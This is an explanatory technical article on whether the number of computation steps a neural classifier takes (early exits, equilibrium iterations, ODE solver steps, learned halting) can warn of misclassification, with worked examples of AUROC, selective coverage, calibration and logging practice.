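# Computation effort as a signal of input difficulty and likely error in neural classifiers

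## What computation effort is and what a failure signal has to do

A neural classifier is a program, fitted to labelled examples, that assigns each input to one of a fixed list of classes. Most classifiers do the same amount of work on every input, but some run longer on certain inputs. For example, a classifier that sorts photographs of animals might answer "cat" after two steps on a clear photograph and after eight steps on a blurred one. If the program prints only the class and the number of steps, the higher count might be a reason for the user to distrust the second answer, or it might be a quirk of how this network runs.

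That number is the network's *effort*, or step count, meaning how many iterations, layers, solver steps or tokens (the word fragments a language model writes) it uses on one input before it answers. Recording it takes almost no extra computation, because the network has already run the steps by the time it answers. If wrong answers tended to take more steps than right ones, the count could serve as a failure signal, a number that warns of a likely error early enough for a person to intervene.

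### How a classifier arrives at an answer

Inside the network, the photograph passes through a series of layers, each of which turns one list of numbers into another. The last layer gives one score per class, and the *softmax* function turns the scores $z_1, \dots, z_K$ into positive numbers that add up to one:

$$p_k = \frac{\exp(z_k)}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} \exp(z_j)}$$

With scores of 2 for cat, 1 for fox and 0 for dog, the outputs are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The network answers "cat", and 0.67 is its *softmax confidence*, the probability it assigns to its chosen class. If the animal is a fox, the answer is a misclassification. The formula does not ensure that 67 of every 100 answers with this confidence are right.

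A conventional network with fifty layers runs all fifty on every photograph. *A Survey on Dynamic Neural Networks* (Montello, Güldenring and colleagues, 2025) describes dynamic neural networks, which instead adjust their computation to the complexity of the input. An early-exit network, for instance, has small extra classifiers at intermediate layers, and computation can end at any of them. A stopping rule (a confidence threshold, a convergence test or a learned halting unit) ends the computation, and a step cap forces an answer if the rule's condition is never met. The survey compares this to human vision, in which people recognize a simple object at a glance but need more time for an occluded one.

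That definition assumes that computation varies with the complexity of the input, which anyone using the count needs to check. A network may do different amounts of work on different inputs for other reasons. The early-exit literature does not establish the link either. Montello and colleagues give no numerical comparison of the methods because the field has no standard experimental protocol, and they ask for a benchmark that would cover how computation varies with input complexity. They also describe "overthinking", in which a network has the right answer at an early layer and loses it at a deeper one, so extra steps can harm as well as help.

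A network that does the same amount of work on every input can still yield something like a step count. In *Generalized Uncertainty of Deep Neural Networks*, Dong (2023) describes *prediction depth*. At each layer, the training examples whose internal representations are nearest to the input's vote on its class, and the prediction depth is the layer at which the answer settles. Dong treats this as a measure of uncertainty, under a definition broad enough to include any number attached to an input. A step count therefore qualifies too, but that doesn't establish whether it is useful.

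### Four things a high count might indicate

The photograph may be hard for anyone. A person would look twice at a leopard lying behind leaves with only one ear and part of a flank showing. But "leopard" is still the only correct label, the training set may have included hundreds of leopards, and the network may well classify the photograph correctly after eight steps.

Ambiguity is different, because looking longer doesn't remove it. Some handwritten strokes look halfway between a 1 and a 7. If half the people who make that stroke mean a 1 and half mean a 7, even the best possible rule is wrong about it half the time. Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, call this source of error Bayes noise. A person can see immediately that the stroke might be either digit, so people don't necessarily take longer on ambiguous inputs.

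An input can also be merely unfamiliar, meaning unlike the training data. A clear line drawing of a cat is easy for a child and has one correct label. A network trained only on photographs might label it correctly, but its accuracy on photographs is no guarantee of that.

Finally, the model may be wrong about an input that is neither hard, ambiguous nor strange. Suppose this network labels an ordinary, well-lit photograph of a ginger cat "fox", although the photograph is much like others in the training set and a second network labels it correctly. The fault lies in the first network. Rabanser and Papernot call the general case approximation error, which occurs when the learned model misclassifies inputs on which the best possible rule would be confident. Such an error need not take eight steps and could come after two.

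Researchers commonly use the word "hard" for all of these conditions. Montello and colleagues use it for inputs that need more computation, whereas Rabanser and Papernot use it for examples that a particular model is likely to get wrong. A claim that a network takes more steps on hard inputs can therefore be true in one sense and false in the other. The conditions also have different remedies. A sharper photograph may help with the leopard. More training may well help with the drawing and the ginger cat, but it will not help with the stroke. For a failure signal, error is the condition that matters, and the other three matter only insofar as they make errors more common.

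Gillis and Trappenberg (2026), in *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, point out that the usual split between noise in the data and uncertainty in the model is a modelling convention that depends on the choice of model and input features. For example, a blurred image of a cat may be ambiguous at 32 pixels across but easy to recognise at 500.

### The signals already in use

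Softmax confidence is the alternative to the step count that takes the least extra computation, since every classifier of this kind already produces it. The usual alternative that takes more is an *ensemble* of several networks, often five, that developers train separately from different random starting points and run on the same input. *Ensemble disagreement* is how much their answers differ. One simple measure is the fraction of pairs that disagree. If three networks out of five answer "cat" and two answer "fox", six of the ten possible pairs disagree, a score of 0.6. Training and running five networks takes five times as much computation as one, which is much of the appeal of a signal that a single network already produces.

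Ensembles can also separate some of the conditions above. Gillis and Trappenberg explain that the entropy of the averaged prediction, a standard measure of how spread out the probabilities are, is high both for an ambiguous input and for one the model lacks the knowledge to judge. Suppose every member gives the halfway stroke a probability of 0.5 for each digit, while on some unfamiliar input half the members are certain of one class and half are certain of another. In both cases the average is 0.5 and 0.5, with an entropy of one bit. But each member's own entropy is one bit for the stroke and zero for the unfamiliar input. Subtracting the members' average entropy from the entropy of the average therefore gives zero for the stroke and one bit for the unfamiliar input. (Counting only the members' predicted labels would lose this difference, because members with probabilities near 0.5 may output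 either label.) A step count from one network can't be broken down this way, so a count of eight is the same whichever condition produced it.

### Scoring a warning signal

To see whether the step count is a good warning of error, suppose the animal classifier labels ten photographs. Its eight correct answers take 2, 2, 2, 3, 3, 4, 5 and 8 steps, and its two errors take 3 and 8.

One common measure is *AUROC*, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen error has a higher warning score than a randomly chosen correct answer, with ties counted as half. Pairing each error with each correct answer here gives sixteen pairs. The eight-step error scores higher than seven correct answers and ties with one, for 7.5 points. The three-step error scores higher than three and ties with two, for 4 points. The AUROC is therefore 11.5 out of 16,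 or about 0.72. A score unrelated to errors gives 0.5 on average, and a perfect one gives 1.

AUROC summarizes how well the counts rank inputs across all thresholds, but a user applies only one. If the system can pass inputs with counts above that threshold to a person, its *coverage* is the share of inputs it still answers, and the user cares about the error rate among those answers.

| Inputs the system answers | Coverage | Error rate among answers |
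|---|---|---|
| All | 100% | 20% |
| Those with at most 5 steps | 80% | 12.5% |
| Those with at most 4 steps | 70% | 14.3% |
| Those with at most 3 steps | 60% | 16.7% |
| Those with at most 2 steps | 30% | 0% |

Refusing the two eight-step photographs removes one error and loses one correct answer. Stricter thresholds then raise the error rate for a while, because they remove correct answers but keep the three-step error. Real test sets are larger and their curves are smoother. *What Can We Learn From The Selective Prediction And Uncertainty Estimation Performance* (Galil, Dabbah and El-Yaniv, 2023) plots this curve for a ResNet18 network on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. With softmax confidence as the score, the error rate is about 5% at full coverage and about 0.5% at 80% coverage.

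The table has no row for 50% coverage because three photographs share a count of 3, and no threshold on the count can separate them. Step counts take few distinct values, so such ties are common. *ShiftGuard* (2026), an evaluation of warning scores for image classifiers, handles ties by averaging over random orderings of the tied inputs. In the example, this gives an expected error rate of 13.3% at 50% coverage. Breaking ties by file order could give anything from 0% to 20%.

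Rabanser and Papernot compare each signal with an ideal ordering that accepts every correct answer before any error. With 80% of answers correct, the ideal ordering makes no errors up to 80% coverage, while ordering by step count gives a 12.5% error rate at that coverage. They call this shortfall the selective-classification gap and bound it by a sum of terms that include Bayes noise, approximation error and ranking error (the accuracy lost by accepting the wrong inputs). A better warning score can reduce the ranking error, but not the Bayes noise from ambiguous inputs such as the halfway stroke.

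Error rates at a fixed coverage also depend on the classifier's overall accuracy. *Failure Detection in Medical Image Classification* (2022) gives the example of an ensemble, which is usually more accurate than a single network and so may have lower error at every coverage even if its failure signal is no better. AUROC avoids some of that bias, but the signal with the highest AUROC does not always give the lowest error rate after refusals. A claim about a step count therefore needs the AUROC, the error rate at a fixed coverage, and the accuracy at full coverage.

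### Ranking and calibration

Ranking errors above correct answers is a different task from accurately estimating the probability of an error. A classifier is *calibrated* if its stated probabilities match observed frequencies, so that answers given with confidence 0.8 are right 80% of the time.

Galil and colleagues use two imaginary stock-market classifiers to show that a model can be well calibrated but unable to separate its right answers from its wrong ones by confidence, or the other way round. Model A is right 95% of the time and gives every answer a confidence of 0.95. It is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence is useless for picking out errors because every right answer ties with every wrong one, so the AUROC is 0.5. Model B is right only 40% of the time, but it gives every right answer 0.6 and every wrong one 0.4. Both values are off by 0.4, since the answers given 0.6 are always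 right and those given 0.4 are always wrong. Its AUROC is still 1, and an investor could avoid every wrong prediction by ignoring the answers given 0.4.

Galil and colleagues note that any number can rank predictions, but only a score between 0 and 1 can be calibrated. A step count must therefore be converted to a probability first. A developer can do this by measuring how often answers that took, say, eight steps are wrong on a labelled test set, and reporting that frequency instead of the count. As long as the error frequency rises with the step count, the conversion does not change the ordering or the AUROC.

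*Temperature scaling*, the standard correction for overconfidence, divides all the class scores by one constant before the softmax. Dong states that this cannot improve the ranking of inputs by softmax confidence, but Galil and colleagues found that it mostly did in a study of 523 image classifiers. A small example shows that scaling can change the ranking. Suppose one photograph has class scores 3, 0 and 0, and another has 2, 0 and −20. Their softmax confidences are 0.91 and 0.88. Halving all the scores changes the confidences to 0.69 and 0.73, which reverses the order. This cannot happen with only two classes. Anyone who compares a step count with softmax confidence should therefore say whether the confidence was scaled first.

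### Why slow answers might be less reliable

The case for using step count as a failure signal draws on the psychology of quick decisions. *A practical introduction to using the drift diffusion model of decision-making* (Myers, Interian and Moustafa, 2022) describes a model in which a person choosing between two responses gathers noisy evidence until the running total reaches one of two boundaries. When the evidence is weaker, the total takes longer on average to reach a boundary and is more likely to reach the wrong one. For example, with boundaries at distance 1 from the start and one unit of noise variance per unit of time, a drift (the average rate at which evidence builds up) of 2 gives 98% correct answers in a mean time of 0.48, while a drift of 0.5 gives 73% in 0.92. Someone who saw only the times could therefore guess that the slower answers were less reliable. If a network's steps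 work like this gathering of evidence, an answer that takes eight steps should be more likely to be wrong than one that takes two.

The inference relies on a mixture of easy and difficult inputs. With fixed boundaries, a starting point midway between them and evidence of constant strength, the model's slow answers are exactly as accurate as its fast ones. Time and error become linked when the strength of the evidence varies from case to case, or when the person accepts less evidence as time passes. Kira, Zylberberg and Shadlen (2025), in *Incorporation of a Cost of Deliberation Time in Perceptual Decision Making*, use the second explanation to account for why their participants' faster decisions were more accurate at equal difficulty. So what a long decision time indicates depends on the stopping rule as well as the evidence. Noise can also reverse the signal. When Zylberberg, Fetsch and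 Shadlen (2016), in *The influence of evidence volatility on choice, reaction time and confidence*, made a moving display more erratic without changing its average motion, people decided sooner and with more confidence, but no more accurately.

A person watching a moving display receives new evidence at every moment, whereas a network usually processes a single unchanging photograph, and a standard network does so without any randomness. Its later steps add no new information about the animal in the photograph. It is therefore a hypothesis that a high step count predicts an error, and it needs separate testing for each network and stopping rule. An AUROC near 0.5 on a large labelled test set would be strong evidence against it.

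## Choosing what to count and how the model decides to stop

A step count records when a stopping rule took effect, so it can reflect only what that rule measures. Early-exit networks stop once their answer is confident enough. Equilibrium networks stop once another iteration would barely change their internal state, and networks with a halting unit stop once a learned score has built up far enough. None of these rules can consult the correct label. Two networks that both took eight steps may have little in common, and one network can take three steps or eight on the same photograph after someone changes a setting. (Prediction depth is an exception, since it needs no stopping rule.)

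### Stopping at a confidence threshold

An early-exit network runs its first block of layers, and the classifier attached there computes softmax probabilities. If the highest probability, $C_1$, reaches a threshold $\theta$, the network returns that class and stops. Otherwise it runs the next block and repeats the test. The last of the $M$ exits has to answer whatever its confidence, so it acts as the step cap. The count is

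$$N = \min\{\, i : C_i \ge \theta \,\}, \quad \text{or } M \text{ if no exit reaches } \theta.$$

Take a network with four exits and a threshold of 0.9. The table gives the highest probability at each exit for three photographs.

| Photograph | Exit 1 | Exit 2 | Exit 3 | Exit 4 | Count |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.95 | not run | not run | not run | 1 |
| B | 0.62 | 0.71 | 0.88 | 0.93 | 4 |
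| C | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.58 | 0.64 | 4 |

Photographs B and C both get a count of 4, but for different reasons. B passes the test at the fourth and last exit, while C never passes and stops there because no exits remain. Their final confidences are 0.93 and 0.64, but the count doesn't reflect that difference. A user who sends every photograph with a count of 4 to a person will send both.

The tie depends on the threshold. At 0.8, B leaves at exit 3 and C still runs to exit 4. At 0.5, all three leave at exit 1, so the count doesn't distinguish them. The program computes the count from the confidences, so a log of the confidence at every exit contains the count and more. The count could still be a better warning than the last confidence alone, because it also depends on the earlier exits.

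Developers usually choose the threshold for speed and accuracy. According to *A Survey of Early Exit Deep Neural Networks in NLP* (Bajpai and Hanawal, 2025), most methods use the value that performs best on validation data, which are labelled examples held back from training. This procedure does not optimize how well the resulting counts separate errors from correct answers. Some systems also change the threshold during use. CeeBERT, a text classifier, adjusts it by trial and error on incoming data, so the same sentence may leave at exit 2 one day and exit 3 the next. MuE, which writes image captions, lowers it as the caption gets longer. Counts from such systems are hard to interpret unless the log also records the threshold in use at the time.

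Training also affects the counts. Some developers fit the main network first, freeze it and then fit the exit classifiers. Others train everything together on a weighted sum of the exits' losses (a loss is the penalty for wrong or unsure answers that training is meant to reduce). A common choice is to weight exit $i$ by $i$, which with four exits puts 40% of the weight on the last exit and 10% on the first. More weight on the first exit would probably make it more confident and lower the counts, even if the final exit hardly changed. Temperature scaling with a constant greater than one lowers every exit's confidence, so no count can fall and some will rise. The counts can also change when the inputs come from a new domain because, as Bajpai and Hanawal note, the distribution of confidence at the exits may shift.

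The stopping test can use measures other than the highest probability. DeeBERT and ElasticBERT, two other text classifiers, stop when the entropy of the class probabilities is low. With three classes, probabilities of 0.6, 0.4 and 0 have an entropy of 0.97 bits, while 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2 have 1.37 bits. With a limit of one bit, the model would stop only on the first input, although the highest probability is 0.6 for both. PABEE stops when several consecutive exits predict the same class. If three have to agree, the model cannot stop before exit 3, and an input gets the same count whether the exits agree with probability 0.4 or 0.99. HASHEE assigns inputs to exits in advance by grouping them, for instance by word frequency, so its count depends on the group and not on anything the classifiers compute.

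All of these rules let the model stop on a confident wrong answer as readily as on a confident right one. Bajpai and Hanawal use the term "fake confidence" for inputs on which a model becomes sure of the wrong class.

### Stopping when the state settles

MuE's exit test compares the internal representations at consecutive layers, on the reasoning that they stop changing once the network has extracted what it needs. Deep equilibrium models make a test of this kind their basic operation. Bai, Kolter and Koltun (2019), in *Deep Equilibrium Models*, replaced the usual stack of different layers with a single transformation $f$, which the network can apply again and again:

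$$z_{k+1} = f(z_k, x), \qquad z_0 = 0.$$

Here $x$ is the input and $z_k$ is the list of numbers that makes up the internal state after $k$ iterations. If the sequence settles, it reaches a fixed point $z^*$, a state that another iteration leaves unchanged, so $f(z^*, x) = z^*$. A final layer turns $z^*$ into class scores. If $f$ contains $L$ layers, $K$ iterations are equivalent to a pass through $K \times L$ layers (*Circular Predictive Coding Unlocks Effective Depth*, 2026), so the iteration count is a kind of depth.

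In practice the state never quite stops moving. The program therefore computes the *residual*, the size of the change from one iteration to the next, and stops when

$$\lVert f(z_k, x) - z_k \rVert < \varepsilon$$

or when it reaches the step cap. The tolerance $\varepsilon$ is a small number that the developer picks.

Suppose the residual starts at 1 and each iteration multiplies it by $r$. After $k$ iterations it is $r^k$, so it reaches $\varepsilon$ after $\ln \varepsilon / \ln r$ iterations, rounded up.

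| Factor $r$ | Steps to reach 0.01 | Steps to reach 0.001 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 7 | 10 |
| 0.8 | 21 | 31 |

The calculated iteration count depends on the starting residual, the factor and the tolerance, not on whether the classification is correct. If the final layer classifies the fixed point of a cat photograph as "fox", the iteration converges just as it would have for the correct label. The count can warn of errors only if photographs with a factor near 0.8 are misclassified more often than those with a factor near 0.5, which can only be checked with labelled data.

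*Circular Predictive Coding Unlocks Effective Depth* attributes the number of iterations to the difficulty of the input and the architecture, both of which affect the rate at which $f$ draws states together. In *Lipschitz Multiscale Deep Equilibrium Models*, Sato (2026) changed the architecture to guarantee convergence, and the new model ran up to 4.75 times as fast on CIFAR-10 with a minor loss of accuracy. Much of the original running time apparently came from the network's design rather than the photographs. In *Consistency Deep Equilibrium Models* (2026), an accelerated model came close to its fixed point almost at once on graph data, where the underlying architecture has a stable fixed point by design. The gain was smaller on language and ImageNet photographs, where the architecture is less constrained. A limit such as "refuse anything above 20 steps" therefore has to be set separately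 for each network.

An input that converges slowly can also stop farther from its fixed point than one that converges quickly, even though both passed the same residual test. If $f$ multiplies the distance between any two states by at most $r < 1$, the distance from $z_k$ to the fixed point is at most the residual divided by $1 - r$. With a residual of 0.001, that limit is 0.002 at $r = 0.5$, 0.005 at $r = 0.8$ and 0.1 at $r = 0.99$. *i-DEQ* (2026), on image restoration, similarly warns that in one of its training set-ups the change between iterations may not reflect how well the fixed point has been approximated.

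Some programs divide the residual by the size of the state. *Consistency Deep Equilibrium Models* plots this relative residual, and *i-DEQ* stops when it falls below 0.0001. The choice between a relative and an absolute residual can change the count considerably. A state of size 50 that moves by 0.02 has a relative residual of 0.0004, so it passes a relative test at 0.001 but fails an absolute test at the same threshold.

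### The solver's share of the count

Repeating $f$ is only the simplest way to find a fixed point. *Reversible Deep Equilibrium Models* (2025) describes how practitioners use stronger solvers to converge faster, originally Broyden's method and more recently Anderson's. Broyden's method searches for a root of $g(z) = f(z, x) - z$ by taking steps

$$z_{k+1} = z_k - \alpha B_k\, g(z_k),$$

where $\alpha$ is a step size and $B_k$ is a running estimate of how the state has to move to bring $g$ to zero. The solver improves that estimate after every step.

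A one-dimensional example shows how the step count depends on the solver. Let $f(z) = 0.8z + 1$, which has its fixed point at 5. Plain repetition from zero gives 1, 1.8, 2.44 and so on, and needs 31 steps to bring the residual to 0.001. Broyden's method with $\alpha = 1$ and an initial estimate of −1 also moves to 1 first. Because that move of 1 lowered $g$ by 0.2, the method next moves five times the remaining value of 0.8 and reaches 5 at the second step. Real networks have thousands of dimensions and no solver finishes in two steps, but the count still depends on the solver. Although Bai and colleagues stress that the model's output does not depend on which root-finding method computes it, the step count does, and so partly measures the solver.

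An iteration may also never converge, and Sato points out that ordinary equilibrium models don't guarantee convergence. With $f(z) = 1 - z$ and a start at zero, the state alternates between 0 and 1, although 0.5 is a fixed point. The run ends at the iteration cap, as does a run that converges too slowly. Only the residuals distinguish the two cases, since they stay at 1 when the state alternates and shrink steadily when convergence is slow.

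### Predictive coding networks

Predictive coding networks, whose design comes from a theory of how the brain processes the senses, also let an internal state settle. Stenlund (2025), in *Introduction to Predictive Coding Networks for Machine Learning*, sets out the algorithm. Each layer holds a list of values $x^{(l)}$ and predicts the values of the layer below it. With the input fixed at the bottom, the network adjusts the values in the other layers to reduce the total squared prediction error, which researchers call the energy:

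$$E = \tfrac{1}{2} \sum_{l} \lVert x^{(l)} - \hat{x}^{(l)} \rVert^2, \qquad x^{(l)} \leftarrow x^{(l)} - \eta\, \frac{\partial E}{\partial x^{(l)}}.$$

Layer $l+1$ produces the prediction $\hat{x}^{(l)}$, and the inference rate $\eta$ scales each update. After the last update, a readout layer turns the top layer's values into class scores.

Stenlund's classifier for CIFAR-10 photographs makes 50 updates on every input, at a rate of 0.05, so the number of updates cannot indicate which inputs are difficult. Stenlund suggests a variation that stops when the latest update is smaller than a threshold, and expects predictable inputs to settle in fewer steps than ambiguous ones. The classifier does not use this variation, so its results do not test that expectation.

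The size of an update depends on the rate $\eta$, the fraction of the remaining distance that each update covers, so a fixed threshold on update size can stop the program at different distances from the resting point. For example, suppose a network has one internal value that starts at a distance of 1 from its resting point, and the program stops when an update is smaller than 0.001. At a rate of 0.5, it stops after 10 steps, about 0.001 from the resting point. At 0.05, it stops after 78 steps and is still about 0.018 away. At 0.0009, the first update is already below the threshold, so the program stops after one step with almost the whole distance left. Dividing the size of the update by $\eta$ before the test prevents this early stop.

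Stenlund's network starts each run from random values, so the logged count for the same photograph can differ between runs, and the answer varies slightly too. During training, the algorithm also adds an error term that depends on the correct label. Counts from training runs therefore reflect information that the network doesn't have when it classifies a new photograph, and a developer who tests the signal on those counts will probably overrate it.

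### Neural differential equations

A neural ordinary differential equation, or neural ODE, treats the state as a quantity that changes continuously over an artificial time. The network specifies the speed and direction of change at each moment, and the output is the state at a fixed end time $T$:

$$\frac{dh(t)}{dt} = f(h(t), t), \qquad h(0) \text{ from the input}, \quad h(T) \text{ to the classifier.}$$

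In *Neural Ordinary Differential Equations*, Chen, Rubanova and colleagues (2018) computed $h(T)$ with standard numerical solvers and got 0.42% test error on the MNIST handwritten digits, compared with 0.41% for a conventional residual network. They interpret the number of times the solver evaluates $f$ as an implicit number of layers. This number depends on the input and the solver's tolerance, and it rose during training.

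An adaptive solver does not test whether the state has settled. It takes a step of length $h$, estimates the error of that step by comparing two approximations of different accuracy, and accepts the step if the error is within tolerance. If the error is too large, it tries again with a shorter step. Berry, Handley and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating massive ensembles of ordinary differential equations*, give the usual measure, here with all components weighted equally:

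$$\text{scaled error} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{D} \sum_{d=1}^{D} \left( \frac{e_d}{\text{atol} + \text{rtol} \cdot \max(|y_d|, |y_d'|)} \right)^2}.$$

The state has $D$ components, $e_d$ is the estimated error in component $d$, and $y_d$ and $y_d'$ are that component's values before and after the step. The developer sets an absolute tolerance (atol) and a relative one (rtol). A step is within tolerance if its scaled error is at most 1. Suppose a one-component state stays near 2, both tolerances are 0.001, and the estimated error is 0.006. The denominator is 0.003, so the scaled error is 2 and the solver rejects the step. With the default settings for a common fifth-order solver, it then multiplies the step length by $0.9 \times 2^{-1/5}$, or about 0.78.

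The count is high when the path from $h(0)$ to $h(T)$ is hard to follow numerically. A state that travels far in a straight line at constant speed needs few steps, while one that swings back and forth needs many, even if it ends near where it started. The solver stops at $T$ even if the state is still moving, so there is no reason to expect a residual near zero from a neural ODE, and its count is not comparable with an equilibrium model's.

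Tolerance affects step counts differently in equilibrium models and ODE solvers. In the equilibrium example with $r = 0.5$, making the tolerance a thousand times tighter adds about 10 steps for every input. With a fifth-order ODE solver, the error of each step is roughly proportional to the fifth power of its length, so the same change multiplies the number of steps by about four. If the solver is instead set to take twenty equal steps, the count is always twenty.

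Researchers must also choose whether to count accepted steps, all attempted steps or evaluations of $f$. Counting only accepted steps leaves out the work a solver does on steps it rejects. Logging errors can also make the count wrong. Early versions of the paper by Chen and colleagues reported that the backward pass (the computation used for training) needed about half as many evaluations as the forward pass. In 2026 Vanni and colleagues traced this to a bug in the logging, and the corrected ratio is about 0.8.

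### Learned halting

Instead of testing confidence or convergence, a network can have an extra output that learns when to stop. Graves (2016), in *Adaptive Computation Time for Recurrent Neural Networks*, added such a *halting unit* to recurrent networks, which apply the same layers repeatedly and carry a state forward. After step $n$ the unit computes a score $h_n$ between 0 and 1 from the current state. The network stops at the first step where the scores add up to nearly one:

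$$N = \min\Big\{\, n : \sum_{i=1}^{n} h_i \ge 1 - \epsilon \,\Big\}.$$

Graves set $\epsilon$ to 0.01. Without this margin, a network could not stop after one step, because a single score cannot reach 1. He also capped the number of steps at $M$, usually 100, to prevent very long runs.

If the scores are 0.3, 0.4 and 0.35, the running totals are 0.3, 0.7 and 1.05, and the network stops at step 3. Its answer is a weighted average of the outputs at all three steps. The weights are the scores, except that the last step gets the remainder $R = 1 - 0.7 = 0.3$. If the probability of "cat" is 0.2, 0.6 and 0.9 at the three steps, the network reports 0.57, which is much less than the 0.9 at the last step. A log should therefore record the output at each step as well as the average.

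Without a time penalty, such a network tends to run for as long as it can, since more computation helps it avoid errors. Graves added a penalty of $\tau (N + R)$ to the training loss, here $3.3\tau$. The count is sensitive to $\tau$, and Graves found no obvious way to choose $\tau$. In one task the network had to judge whether a list of 64 numbers contained an odd number of ones. The mean error was almost 40% without adaptive computation and below 5% with $\tau$ at 0.03 or less. But when $\tau$ was low, the average number of steps varied widely between networks that differed only in their random starting points, so accuracy doesn't determine the count. In another task, which required chains of logical operations, higher values of $\tau$ reduced the count to one step for every input.

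The penalized quantity can also differ from the number of steps the network runs. Graves tried treating the scores as stopping probabilities and penalizing the expected number of steps. Training then produced networks with a first score just below the threshold, followed by zeros and finally one large score. With scores of 0.98 at step 1, 0.9 at step 10 and zero in between, the expected number is 1.16, but the network runs for 10 steps. Logging the expected number instead of the actual count would miss most of the computation.

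Larger models are also sensitive to the time penalty. In *LT2*, Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied looped transformers, language models that pass text through the same layers several times. They report that a small change in the penalty can move a model from stopping after one pass on every token to using the maximum number of passes on every token. In either case all inputs get the same count, so the AUROC is exactly 0.5. They chose to train with a fixed number of passes, and if a model keeps to that number, its count can't distinguish between inputs either.

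### A distribution over stopping steps

PonderNet replaces the running total with a probability. Banino, Balaguer and Blundell (2021), in *PonderNet*, trained a unit whose output $\lambda_n$ is the probability of stopping at step $n$ if the network has not stopped before. The overall probability of stopping at step $n$ is

$$p_n = \lambda_n \prod_{j=1}^{n-1} (1 - \lambda_j).$$

If the network's stopping outputs are 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9 at the first three steps and the cap is 4, it stops at step 1 with probability 0.2, at step 2 with probability 0.4, at step 3 with probability 0.36 and at the cap with probability 0.04. During use, it draws a random number at each step to decide whether to stop, and its answer is the prediction at the step where it stops, not an average over steps. The same photograph can therefore get any count from 1 to 4, and its label may change with the count. The expected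 count, here 2.24, doesn't have this noise, but calculating it exactly requires running every step up to the cap, which gives up the time saved by stopping early. A developer can also reduce the noise by averaging the counts from several runs.

The training loss averages the task loss over the stopping steps and adds a term that keeps the distribution close to a prior, a preset guess about how long the network should run:

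$$\sum_{n} p_n\, \mathcal{L}(y, \hat{y}_n) + \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(p \,\Vert\, p_G(\lambda_p)\big).$$

In this formula, $\mathcal{L}(y, \hat{y}_n)$ is the loss of the answer at step $n$, and KL measures how far apart two distributions are. The prior $p_G$ assumes the same stopping probability $\lambda_p$ at every step, so its average is $1/\lambda_p$ steps, and $\beta$ sets how strongly the prior influences training. On a version of Graves's odd-or-even task, Banino and colleagues found that networks trained with a prior average of 10 steps used only about 3. Only a prior average of roughly one step prevented the network from solving the task.

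That robustness may not extend to other tasks. *Stabilizing Extrapolation in Looped Transformers via Learned Stochastic Stopping* (2026) compared a PonderNet-style objective with a different training method on binary addition. The PonderNet-style version was sensitive to the order of the training data, and its stopping distribution often collapsed to almost deterministic, possibly because depths favoured by chance early in training get more weight in the loss, improve faster and attract still more probability. A histogram of counts on held-out data, for several training runs, will show whether the distribution has collapsed. If nearly all inputs have the same count, there is no point in testing the count as a warning.

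### Saving time and predicting correctness

The halting units in Adaptive Computation Time and PonderNet learn from the task loss together with a time penalty or a prior on the number of steps. This training rewards a further step if it improves the answer enough to outweigh the penalty or prior, which is different from rewarding further steps whenever the answer is likely to be wrong. The two criteria can lead to opposite results, with a high step count under one and a low count under the other.

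For a stroke halfway between a 1 and a 7, the best possible answer has an expected loss of $\ln 2$, or 0.69, and more computation cannot reduce it. With a penalty of 0.05 per step, an ideal time-saving unit stops at once. For a messy but legible 7, suppose the probability of the correct digit rises from 0.6 at the first step to 0.97 at the second. The loss then falls from 0.51 to 0.03, a reduction much larger than the penalty. Later steps can reduce the loss by at most 0.03, so the unit stops at step 2. The ambiguous stroke therefore has the lower step count, even though the network gets it wrong half the time.

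Trained networks do not necessarily reach this ideal, but Graves observed something like it. A network that predicted the next character of Wikipedia text took extra steps at the spaces between words. It took no extra steps on ID numbers, which are essentially random, although its predictions there were very uncertain. Graves saw this as an advantage because the step count could help separate structure from noise, but it is a drawback for someone who wants a warning of errors, because errors are most certain to occur on unpredictable inputs.

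A halting unit can instead learn to predict whether the current answer is right. Banino and colleagues describe earlier work by Bolukbasi and colleagues in which the network stops when the part used so far probably already gives the correct answer. BERxiT, one of the early-exit systems in the survey by Bajpai and Hanawal, uses a separate small network to estimate how uncertain the input is. A developer could train such a unit by recording whether each exit's answer was correct on each labelled example. These examples should be held out from the classifier's training, because a classifier often gets nearly all of its training examples right, which would leave few errors for the unit to learn from. If the network stops at a predicted correctness of 0.9, the messy 7 leaves at step 2, while the ambiguous stroke stays at 0.5 and runs to the cap.

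With a unit of this kind, a high count is directly linked to error. But the unit's estimate is available at every step, and the count is a coarser version of that estimate, just as it was a coarser version of confidence for photographs B and C. The estimate at the last step is therefore worth keeping.

### What to record

The raw count is the minimum to record, and it is of limited use without a flag for whether the cap ended the run. Photographs B and C would differ on that flag. Programs often skip the stopping test at the last exit because the model gives the same answer whether or not the test passes, so the developer may have to add the test to set the flag.

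For convergence rules, the final residual can recover some of the information lost to the cap. Suppose two inputs start with a residual of 1, which is multiplied at each step by 0.75 for one input and 0.8 for the other. They need 25 and 31 steps to reach 0.001. With a cap of 20, both get a count of 20, but their final residuals are about 0.003 and 0.012, so the residuals still rank the inputs in the right order.

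| Record | Reason |
|---|---|
| Raw count for each input | Averages hide ties and counts that never vary |
| Whether the cap ended the run | Separates "passed at the last step" from "never passed" |
| Residual at the end, or at every step | Orders inputs that hit the cap and reveals oscillation |
| Class and confidence at every step | Allows other thresholds to be tried later without rerunning the network |
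| Halting scores, if there are any | Give the expected count and the weights of an averaged answer |
| Threshold or tolerance, cap, solver and its version, step size, starting state and random seed | Each can change the count while the input stays the same |
| Batch size and batch handling | Other inputs may affect the count |

To use the full confidence record, the developer has to run at least the test set through every exit, because an input that leaves at exit 1 has no later confidences to log. In language models that halt separately on each token, such as those Deng and colleagues discuss, one text yields many counts. Keeping all of them lets the developer decide later whether the maximum or the mean is the better signal, but the developer should make that choice before looking at the test results.

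Hardware usually processes inputs in batches, and some ODE solvers treat a whole batch as one large problem. According to Berry and colleagues, the widely used library torchdiffeq does this, advancing all inputs together with one step size, so they share one count. Diffrax, another library, gives each input its own steps, but its loop runs until the slowest input has finished. Elapsed time is then the same for the whole batch and can't stand in for each input's count.

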